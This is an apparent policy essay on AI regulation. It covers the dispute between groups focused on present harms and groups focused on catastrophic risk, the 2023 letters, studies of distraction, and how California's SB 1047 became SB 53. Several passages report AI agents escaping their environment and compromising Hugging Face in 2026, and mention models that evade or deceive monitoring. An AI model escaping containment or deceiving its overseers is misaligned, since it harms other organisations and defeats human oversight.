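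AI Now's record suggests that people can support both openness and prior approval. Its co-director Amba Kak signed Mozilla's statement in the same year that the institute proposed making companies prove their systems harmless before release. Neither document had to specify what should happen when a developer can't prove this about a model it wants to publish. A legislator drafting a rule that applies above a certain level of capability does have to specify this, and the default matters more than the wording of the test. Allowing publication until an authority proves danger means that some dangerous weights will be published while the danger is still disputed, whereas forbidding it until the developer proves safety may mean that small developers never publish a capable model.

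## Ranking present harms against catastrophic risk

Supporters of AI regulation could agree on the content of every bill and still disagree about which should come first. Legislatures pass few major technology laws, and an agency that hires ten biologists may have no money left for statisticians who can detect bias. Ranking harms therefore means choosing how to divide limited legislative time and agency budgets. Many groups focused on present harms also claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

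### What is scarce

Present harms and catastrophic risks compete for hearing time, agency inspectors and newspaper front pages. A committee that spends Tuesday morning on loss of control can't spend it on hiring software. They compete less for space in a law, since a bill can have one chapter on biological weapons and another on discrimination, although each chapter brings its own opponents and takes time to negotiate.

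Public concern about present harms does not come at the expense of concern about catastrophic risk. The organisers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* published a poll of 1,004 likely voters alongside it, in which 73% wanted protection for children against manipulative AI and 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone could prove it safe. The two figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have wanted both.

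Research money falls in between because budgets can grow. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on AI research, half of it on present harms and half on catastrophic risk. After a warning, it adds $50 million for catastrophic risk alone. The share for present harms falls from a half to a third, but the amount is still $50 million. A researcher who studies bias has lost nothing unless the government would otherwise have given her part of the new money. If the government had kept the total at $100 million and moved $25 million from present harms to catastrophic risk, her field would have lost half its funding. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that catastrophic risk is distracting from present harms, unless we have some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

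### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter mixed the two kinds of harm, with questions about whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and take all their jobs, and whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace them. Its first reference was the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models could be too big.

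The four disowned the letter within days. In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, they said that the harms of AI were already present and resulted from the acts of people and corporations, and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they said they were not surprised that the Future of Life Institute had written such a letter, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign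 citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied the next day that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argued that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

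An editorial in *Nature* followed in June, urging people in its headline to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. It made two objections, which the AI Now Institute reproduced. The first was that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply, argued that the editorial was wrong to dismiss existential risk, because a disaster this large deserves attention even if it is improbable.

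Some people on the catastrophic-risk side refused to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the danger of catastrophe was no reason to stop discussing present harms.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, have not changed their minds. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of organised labour, held a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) deplored his choice of topic. Maréchal, a former policy advocate at the Center for Democracy and Technology, added that too many progressives in Washington wanted to ally with effective altruists merely because both were fighting the technology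 industry. The effective altruism movement funds much of the work on catastrophic risk. In May, Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products distracted from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab (2026).

The catastrophic-risk groups have moved further. In an October 2023 joint letter on licensing, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice promised to address both present harms and emerging threats. By 2026, the institute was promoting the declaration, which includes child protection and privacy alongside a ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement named only extinction, has also helped measure how much paid work AI can automate, according to its newsletter.

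This change may be partly tactical. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the researchers worked at the Seismic Foundation, which later signed the declaration. A present-harm group might reasonably wonder whether its new allies would still campaign on these issues if messages about extinction became more persuasive. But a group that campaigns for a child-safety law helps to pass it even if its reasons are tactical.

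Some people from the other camp supported the declaration, including Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now leads the Signal Foundation. Neither AI Now nor DAIR appears on the declaration's list of organisations.

Loss of control has become partly a present harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and employed Mitchell when she criticised the pause letter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier model development. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development.

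The incident has not removed the old suspicion of the companies. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to let it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories. On the podcast, Maréchal had objected that discussions of rogue AI blame the machine when people build it, deploy it and profit from it. The same objection applies to the Hugging Face attack, where one company's decisions exposed another to harm. A group focused on catastrophic risk can agree that people are responsible and still believe the danger is just as serious.

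### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

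The researchers assigned each participant to a group. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

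As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in first or second experiment | Effect in third experiment |
|---|---|---|
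| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number. After that, only the first rise of 0.18 was clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42 had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The fall is the only result that supports the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

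In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction stops people caring about bias. But participants answered after reading five headlines once, and years of coverage might affect them differently. They could also rate both harms highly, whereas a minister with one budget has to trade spending on one against spending on the other. Hoes herself drew a limited conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks did not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

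*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

### Press, money and legislation

News coverage offers little support for the distraction claim. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified articles about AI risk by the kinds of risk they mentioned, and an article could count in more than one category.

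| Kind of risk | North American articles | European articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Existential | 6.7% | 9.0% |

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasize tangible harms, including misinformation and malicious use, more than academic papers do. Counting articles doesn't show which ones ministers read, and press attention changes quickly. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* remarked that people had moved on from talking about extinction to using AI for work, school and children's parties. By September, the press was again covering warnings from inside the AI laboratories.

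The evidence on money is weaker. Maréchal said that effective altruists were putting large sums into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, but she gave no figures. Even with figures, one would need to know where the money would have gone otherwise, since a donor who fears extinction might have given nothing to a civil-rights group. By contrast, a fellowship programme that places thirty specialists in catastrophic risk in congressional offices fills jobs that other specialists might have had.

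In 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer's AI InsightForums, a series of meetings for legislators, devoted one of nine sessions to existential risk. Bender and Hanna cite this as proof that the subject already gets attention. But with one session in nine, the subject hardly dominated the forums, unless it deserved no time at all, which is roughly their view.

The legislative record is harder to interpret. Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, while Colorado weakened its law on discriminatory software and the European Union postponed its rules on high-risk uses. Lawmakers may have ranked catastrophic risk first, or employers and banks may fight laws that apply to them and ignore laws that apply to about five AI developers. The second explanation fits better, because the stated reasons in Colorado and Brussels were the burden on business and missing technical standards.

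One version of the distraction claim holds that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts investment to the companies, which leads people to neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. It also questions whether more investment must lead to neglect, since companies worry about immediate harms that damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms. That danger comes from the companies' lobbying and would exist whatever they said about extinction.

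People who want less regulation of any kind now use the word "distraction" too. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who called the idea that human-level AI was imminent a harmful distraction, but was not asking for bias audits instead. An article in Asia Times made the opposite complaint, arguing that years of work on bias, privacy and jobs had addressed important issues but left the companies' stated goal of superintelligence untouched.

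### How the UK institute narrowed its work

An agency's priorities can change while public concern stays the same. Suppose an institute has 100 testers, of whom 30 check AI models for bias and 70 check whether the models help with weapons and hacking. In a survey, people rate their concern about bias at eight out of ten. The minister then moves all 30 bias testers to weapons and hacking, leaving nobody at the institute to work on bias. Few voters know what the institute tests, so a new survey gives the same result. If the experienced bias testers leave, a later minister who wants to reverse the decision will need years to replace them.

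Something similar may have happened in Britain in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

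The government denied that this changed the institute's purpose. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement made the same day, Kyle said the team had "always focussed on" these priorities. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, told Fortune (2025) that it had concentrated on security from the start. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that, according to the department, the institute would no longer focus on bias. It also quoted an alarmed associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society. The institute's mandate now leaves out bias, whether or not bias was part of its earlier focus.

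Kyle said his own department would continue to deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce discrimination. Bias therefore remained part of the government's work, but supporting new tools is different from testing new models in cooperation with their developers, as the institute does.

The change does not fit the distraction claim neatly, because the institute took on more work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. Kyle's letter also still acknowledged that the models themselves could be dangerous. The change separated security from rights, and put both loss of control and fraud under security. An earlier House of Lords report had made a similar division. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the Lords thought fears for human existence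 were exaggerated and warned against letting them distract from immediate problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation.

Talk of extinction was not obviously the cause either, because policymakers at the Paris AI summit that same month moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings. Governments were turning towards economic growth and defence, and both bias and extinction received less attention. The AI Now Institute objected mainly to the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, warning that frontier models used for national security posed serious risks. The episode shows how much a minister can change without any shift in public opinion, so surveys like Hoes and Gilardi's can't show whether an institution has neglected a harm.

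### Attempts to unite the two concerns

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way out of the dispute before it became famous. He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", but thought it more useful to distinguish people who develop AI out of intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society. On that view, Gebru and Tegmark belong to the same faction. That faction would still have to divide its money and hearings between present harms and catastrophic risk, and Baum doesn't say how.

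Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) argues that it is a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. Secrecy is one shared cause. A company that hides its test results can conceal either a biased hiring tool or a model that deceives its operators, so a duty to disclose those results helps with both.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter also cited, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that harms from existing AI systems can magnify other dangers. If recommendation software spreads false claims about vaccines, for instance, a society will cope worse with a severe pandemic, even one that has nothing to do with AI.

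This argument gives a catastrophic-risk group a reason to care about some present harms more than others. False claims about vaccines would rank high. A program that rejects qualified women would probably rank low, because it is hard to see how it could lead to the end of civilisation. A civil-rights group could find that its members' injuries counted only for their contribution to catastrophic risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that the effect on other risks comes on top of the harm to present society, so their argument does not require this ranking. A funder who cares only about existential risk might still apply it.

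In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh broadens the definition of catastrophe. The usual definition covers only the decisive kind, a sudden event such as an attack by a superintelligent system. She adds an accumulative kind, in which smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, a country might lose reliable news, then trust in its elections, then secure power and payment systems. It could have recovered from any one of these losses, but after all three, a moderate shock causes it to collapse.

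If she is right, work on manipulation or surveillance is also work on existential risk. But nobody knows where the thresholds are or which harms add up. People could argue that almost any problem contributes, and an agency with 100 testers would still have to choose which ones to work on. The two kinds of catastrophe also call for different remedies. The power to stop a single dangerous model does little against slow decay across many institutions, and strengthening those institutions may not help much against one very capable model.

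In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed incompletely theorized agreements, which leave such questions open, but they acknowledged several limits. Such an agreement is a stopgap for cases where action is urgent and deeper agreement is far off, and someone who thinks AI policy can wait has no reason to accept it. A badly drafted one may also hide a lack of real agreement. Their example was a promise that developers should ensure "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. The declaration is open to the same criticism where it demands, for instance, that AI be trustworthy, though its call for legal liability is more specific.

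### Rules that serve both concerns and rules that can't

A whistleblower law can protect people who report either kind of harm, if it is drafted broadly. Suppose one engineer learns that her company hid a test in which a model evaded monitoring, and another learns that his company sold a hiring tool after it failed a bias test. A law that forbids retaliation against employees who report a danger to the public or a breach of law protects both engineers, while one limited to reports of catastrophic risk protects only the first. The broader wording barely weakens the first engineer's protection and needs almost no extra public money, so a catastrophic-risk group has little reason to resist it, except that covering more employers creates more opponents.

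Incident reporting serves both those who prioritize present harms and those who prioritize catastrophic risk, until an agency has to choose which report to investigate. Liability and watermarking also address several harms at once. Critics of the pause letter had also proposed watermarking, so in 2023 the two sides supported at least one identical measure while attacking each other's motives.

Other rules help only one side. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have changed any hiring program already in use. A test for whether a model can help grow a pathogen needs biologists and secure laboratories, while a bias test needs records of real applicants. An agency might run both tests, but not with the same staff.

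Measures against present harms and measures against catastrophic risk sometimes conflict. To catch somebody planning a biological attack, a developer may want to keep users' conversations for years and scan them. The declaration's signatories want people to have the right to delete their personal data, and a developer that honours every deletion request will destroy evidence. Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by letting companies keep only the conversations their systems flag as dangerous, for a limited time and under outside supervision, but they cannot remove it entirely because some dangerous users will look harmless at first.

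### Order of priority and denial

Some supporters of regulation agree that present harms and catastrophic risks are both real but disagree about which should come first. The Brookings essay, for example, advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks but still to understand the existential threat. This dispute is easy to confuse with another, in which one side denies that the other's harm exists. Bender, for example, said on the podcast that the discussion of superintelligence was about "something imagined, rather than something real".

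The dispute over which harms to address first depends partly on facts. Suppose a disaster would kill 100 million people. If its chance is one in a thousand each year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, and most people would want the government to spend heavily on preventing it. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, and almost any present harm looks more pressing. Evidence such as the Hugging Face attack can change these estimates, but it can't settle whether to multiply in this way or how to compare a death with a lost job. Bender and Maréchal mock counting the trillions of people who might live in the future. That disagreement is about values, but it doesn't affect the calculation above, which counts only people who could die soon.

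Priority is also easy to divide between the two kinds of harm. A Senate committee can give extinction one session in nine or three in nine, and a legislature can reserve part of an agency's budget for each kind of harm. Groups could also trade votes. A civil-rights organisation might support a frontier-model bill this year in return for a vote on hiring software next year, though after Colorado and the EU it would be wise to ask for both votes on the same day. It is somewhat encouraging that Public Citizen and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed a text that calls for a ban on superintelligence, but signing it did not require them to give up a hearing, a grant or a bill.

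People who think catastrophic risk is imaginary are unlikely to compromise by splitting a budget, because they would consider any share spent on that risk wasted. Facts could settle the dispute in principle, but the two sides don't agree on whose judgement counts. When Sanders cited leading computer scientists, Bender answered that many of them no longer do science. Without a forum that both sides respect, new evidence is likely to lead to new rebuttals. Bender and Hanna recorded their episode before the summer's escape, so it doesn't show how they would judge that attack.

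The denial is also one-sided. Catastrophic-risk groups usually say that bias and job loss are real before turning to something else, which leaves them free to bargain. They could offer recognition as well as money. In the experiments on peace deals in the Middle East, recognition of the other side's claims had more effect than payment on people who held a matter sacred. Plainly acknowledging that companies, not mysterious machines, are responsible for what AI systems do might have a similar effect on Bender's side, although nobody has tested this.

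People who think superintelligence is a fantasy can vote for a liability law written by a catastrophic-risk group, as long as it also covers the harms they care about. They would probably oppose the same law if its opening findings warned of human extinction, because they believe such warnings advertise AI companies' products. The group could delete those findings without changing the duties in the law, though it would lose a statement it values.

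## What was traded between California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on the most capable AI models. The California legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Because the author, the governor and the dangers addressed were the same, the differences between the bills are unusually good evidence of what supporters of regulation will give up to get a law.

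### The provisions compared

The table's first column shows SB 1047 as of 20 March 2024, six weeks after Wiener introduced it, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The second shows the bill as passed, using the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The third shows SB 53 as signed into law, using the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

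| Provision | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute, plus some fine-tuned models | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Before training | Certify the model as safe, under penalty of perjury, or adopt safeguards | Adopt a safety protocol and safeguards | No specific duty |
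| Before release | Test the model, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Assess the model, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report, including risk assessments for large developers |
| Penalties | 10% of development cost, excluding labour, then 30% | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, and damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Required unless certified safe | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
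| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
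| Cloud companies | Check customers and publish prices | Check customers | No duties |
| Public computing | CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute |

The biggest change concerns models that do badly in safety tests. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing the model while an unreasonable risk of mass casualties remained. SB 53 lets a large developer release it after publishing a summary of the assessment, unless the release violates the developer's frontier AI framework, the plan it must publish for managing catastrophic risks. But the developer writes that framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

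SB 53 requires developers to report fewer incidents than SB 1047 would have. Suppose AI agents escape from a test and break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in 2026, and nobody is injured. SB 1047 would have required a report if a model acting without a user's request had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. The developer might still have to report the break-in on another ground, for example if the model had deceived the developer to defeat its monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

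SB 53's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's but easier to impose. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine for a missing document, but the maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Developers below the revenue threshold have some reporting duties, but the clause on fines does not mention those developers.

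### Changes to SB 1047 before the veto

Some early amendments made SB 1047 stricter. In the March text, a developer could avoid most of the safeguards by certifying before training that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) set out amendments that removed this exemption, required outside audits from 2028 and let the state update the compute threshold from 2027. The final bill required the audits from 2026 instead.

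Other changes narrowed the bill. The March text covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By June, a new model had to exceed that amount and cost more than $100 million to train. The change excluded capable models that were cheap to train, but it helped Wiener answer the complaint that the bill would burden start-ups. Trade associations had also objected that the bill would cover customers who fine-tuned someone else's model. In the passed text, a fine-tuned model counted as a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

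The oversight body also became weaker. The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' safety certificates each year and advised the attorney general on possible violations. The June amendments placed it under a five-member board. The passed bill removed the division and kept only a larger board, which would approve regulations and guidance. It also replaced the June text's requirement that a safety protocol give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks with a requirement of "reasonable care", a standard familiar from negligence law. Finally, the passed bill dropped the attorney general's explicit power to ask a court to order a model's weights deleted.

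Economic Security California Action, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, lost a provision it had argued for. The March text required cloud companies, and developers that sold access to their models, to publish uniform prices, and it prohibited anticompetitive discrimination. The group told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some competitors over others. The price rules stayed in the June text but were not in the bill that passed. SB 53 has no price rules either, but the group sponsored it too.

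SB 53 kept CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that cannot afford to rent enough chips. The project aims to widen access to computing through public spending instead of price regulation, and few groups opposed it. Even the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, praised CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute had asked for limits on private donations to the project so that regulated companies could not influence it. The final texts of both bills allowed donations without those limits, but the institute still supported SB 53.

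The concessions did not win over SB 1047's main business opponents. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued five days before the Assembly vote, a business coalition still strongly opposed the bill and said no amount of fine-tuning could fix it. According to The Verge, most of the AI industry opposed the bill, as did former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight Democratic members of Congress from California.

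The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly, so Wiener needed the governor's support more than he needed additional legislators.

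### The veto message and the expert group

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the argument that the state had no role in regulating AI's potential effects on national security. In his veto message for SB 1047, reproduced in the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), he made three main objections. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

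SB 53 does little to address the first two objections. It uses the same compute threshold, reserves most duties for companies with large revenues, and does not regulate high-risk uses such as hiring. It addresses the third objection better, since its main purpose is to gather information about the risks. Newsom's stated reasons therefore explain only part of what changed. He may also have had reasons he left out of the veto message, such as the opposition of the state's largest companies.

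After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks. It also suggested mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, and protection for employees who report dangers that break no existing law. SB 53 contains a version of each of these ideas.

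Expert advice can explain SB 53's emphasis on disclosure, but not the ways Wiener's bill departed from the experts' report. The experts emphasised independent evaluation, which SB 53 does not require. They cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, pointing out that DeepSeek, though small, had built an influential model. Wiener kept such a threshold and raised it. The experts also wanted a way to update the thresholds and even replace the measures behind them. SB 53 only lets a state department recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

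### What Wiener gave up in 2025

SB 53 was stricter a few weeks before it passed. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030, applied to developers with more than $100 million in revenue and allowed fines of up to $10 million. They also let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation and protected contractors who reported dangers. By the amendments of 5 September, Wiener had given up all of these provisions. He had also agreed to override local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers and to keep companies' assessments of models they use internally out of public view. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said these and other cuts were meant to address opposition.

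The cuts made the bill more acceptable to some companies. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which had strongly opposed SB 1047, took the milder position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. They thanked Wiener for reducing the detail that companies had to publish.

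Wiener did not concede everything the three trade groups wanted. They asked for 60 days to correct violations before the state could impose a fine, but the signed law has no correction period. They opposed special whistleblower rules for the AI industry, which the law keeps. They also objected to quarterly reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. The law keeps these reports, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

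The whistleblower rules give employees strong protection in one respect. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But outside experts the developer hires to attack its model and find weaknesses do not have this protection.

The concessions reduced the number of votes against the bill, especially in the Assembly, but did not bring more votes in favour. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Both totals in favour were slightly lower than for SB 1047. The main benefit of the concessions was probably Newsom's signature. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he described the law as a blueprint for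 other states.

### Who supported each bill

In April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters of SB 1047. Most were AI safety organisations or small technology companies. The only union was a district council of iron workers, and the list included no major civil-rights or child-safety group. By September 2024, support had broadened to include the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation, and The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published letters from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her.

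Only 12 of the original 41 are among the 48 supporters of SB 53 that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed on 9 September 2025. They include the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the iron workers. Many of the missing 29 are small companies or student groups that may not have written again. The absence of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is more important, because it had co-sponsored SB 1047. The Secure AI Project took its place as a sponsor. The fund did not register opposition to SB 53, but it may have found the bill too weak or moved its effort elsewhere.

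SB 53 drew more support from groups concerned with present harms. Its backers included the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU's California branch, TechEquity Action, Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute. A separate Assembly list adds Mothers Against Media Addiction and Parents Together Action. SEIU supported SB 1047 later in 2024, and some of the other groups may have too, so they did not necessarily back SB 53 because it was weaker.

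Unions gained reserved seats on the body that would plan CalCompute. Under SB 1047, labour representatives were among those eligible for the 14-member body, but the bill did not set their number. SB 53 reserves three seats for them and three for other public-interest representatives, such as consumer advocates. The body needs separate funding and must dissolve after delivering its plan, so the gain is small and unlikely to explain the unions' support on its own.

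SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her are on neither the support nor the opposition list for SB 53. Their absence does not show that they objected to the cuts, because in 2024 they wrote to Newsom after the legislature had passed SB 1047, and a similar letter in 2025 would have arrived too late for the lists. The Leadership Conference is also on neither list, nor is any group that campaigns mainly for open-source AI.

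Open-source developers may have objected less to SB 53 partly because it dropped a duty they could hardly fulfil. SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model did not cause critical harm, including many copies that other people had fine-tuned. In 2024 the Assembly committee tried to reassure these developers that the bill's shutdown requirement applied only to models they controlled, and SB 1047 as passed reserved a board seat for the open-source community. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement as well.

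The lists of SB 53's supporters are weaker evidence of agreement to the final cuts than they appear. The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote a letter praising the attorney general's power to update the law's scope, but the September amendments had removed that power, so the letter was evidently about an earlier version. The Chamber of Progress likewise attacked a $100 million compute test that was no longer in the bill. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The sponsors did remain sponsors, which is stronger evidence of acceptance than the listing of forty other groups.

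### New York's RAISE Act and the first year in California

By September 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul had yet to decide whether to sign it. Like SB 53, it required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. But it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, protected contractors as well as employees, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 went further in requiring a public report on each new model.

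When New York adopted California's definitions in March 2026, it gave up its clauses on distilled models and audits but kept its faster incident reporting. California's compromise had become the starting point for New York's bargain, which made stricter terms harder for New York's sponsors to defend because companies could ask for the same rules in both states. The shorter reporting deadline was easier to keep because a company can meet it without building a different model or applying a different definition.

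SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but the public can't yet judge how well its reporting system works. Incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and whistleblower reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymised summaries are due from January 2027, and the Department of Technology must advise on the law's definitions by the same month. Before the law passed, the state's Department of Justice estimated that enforcement would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, which its existing budget could not cover. New York's law is not yet in force, so it has no enforcement record.

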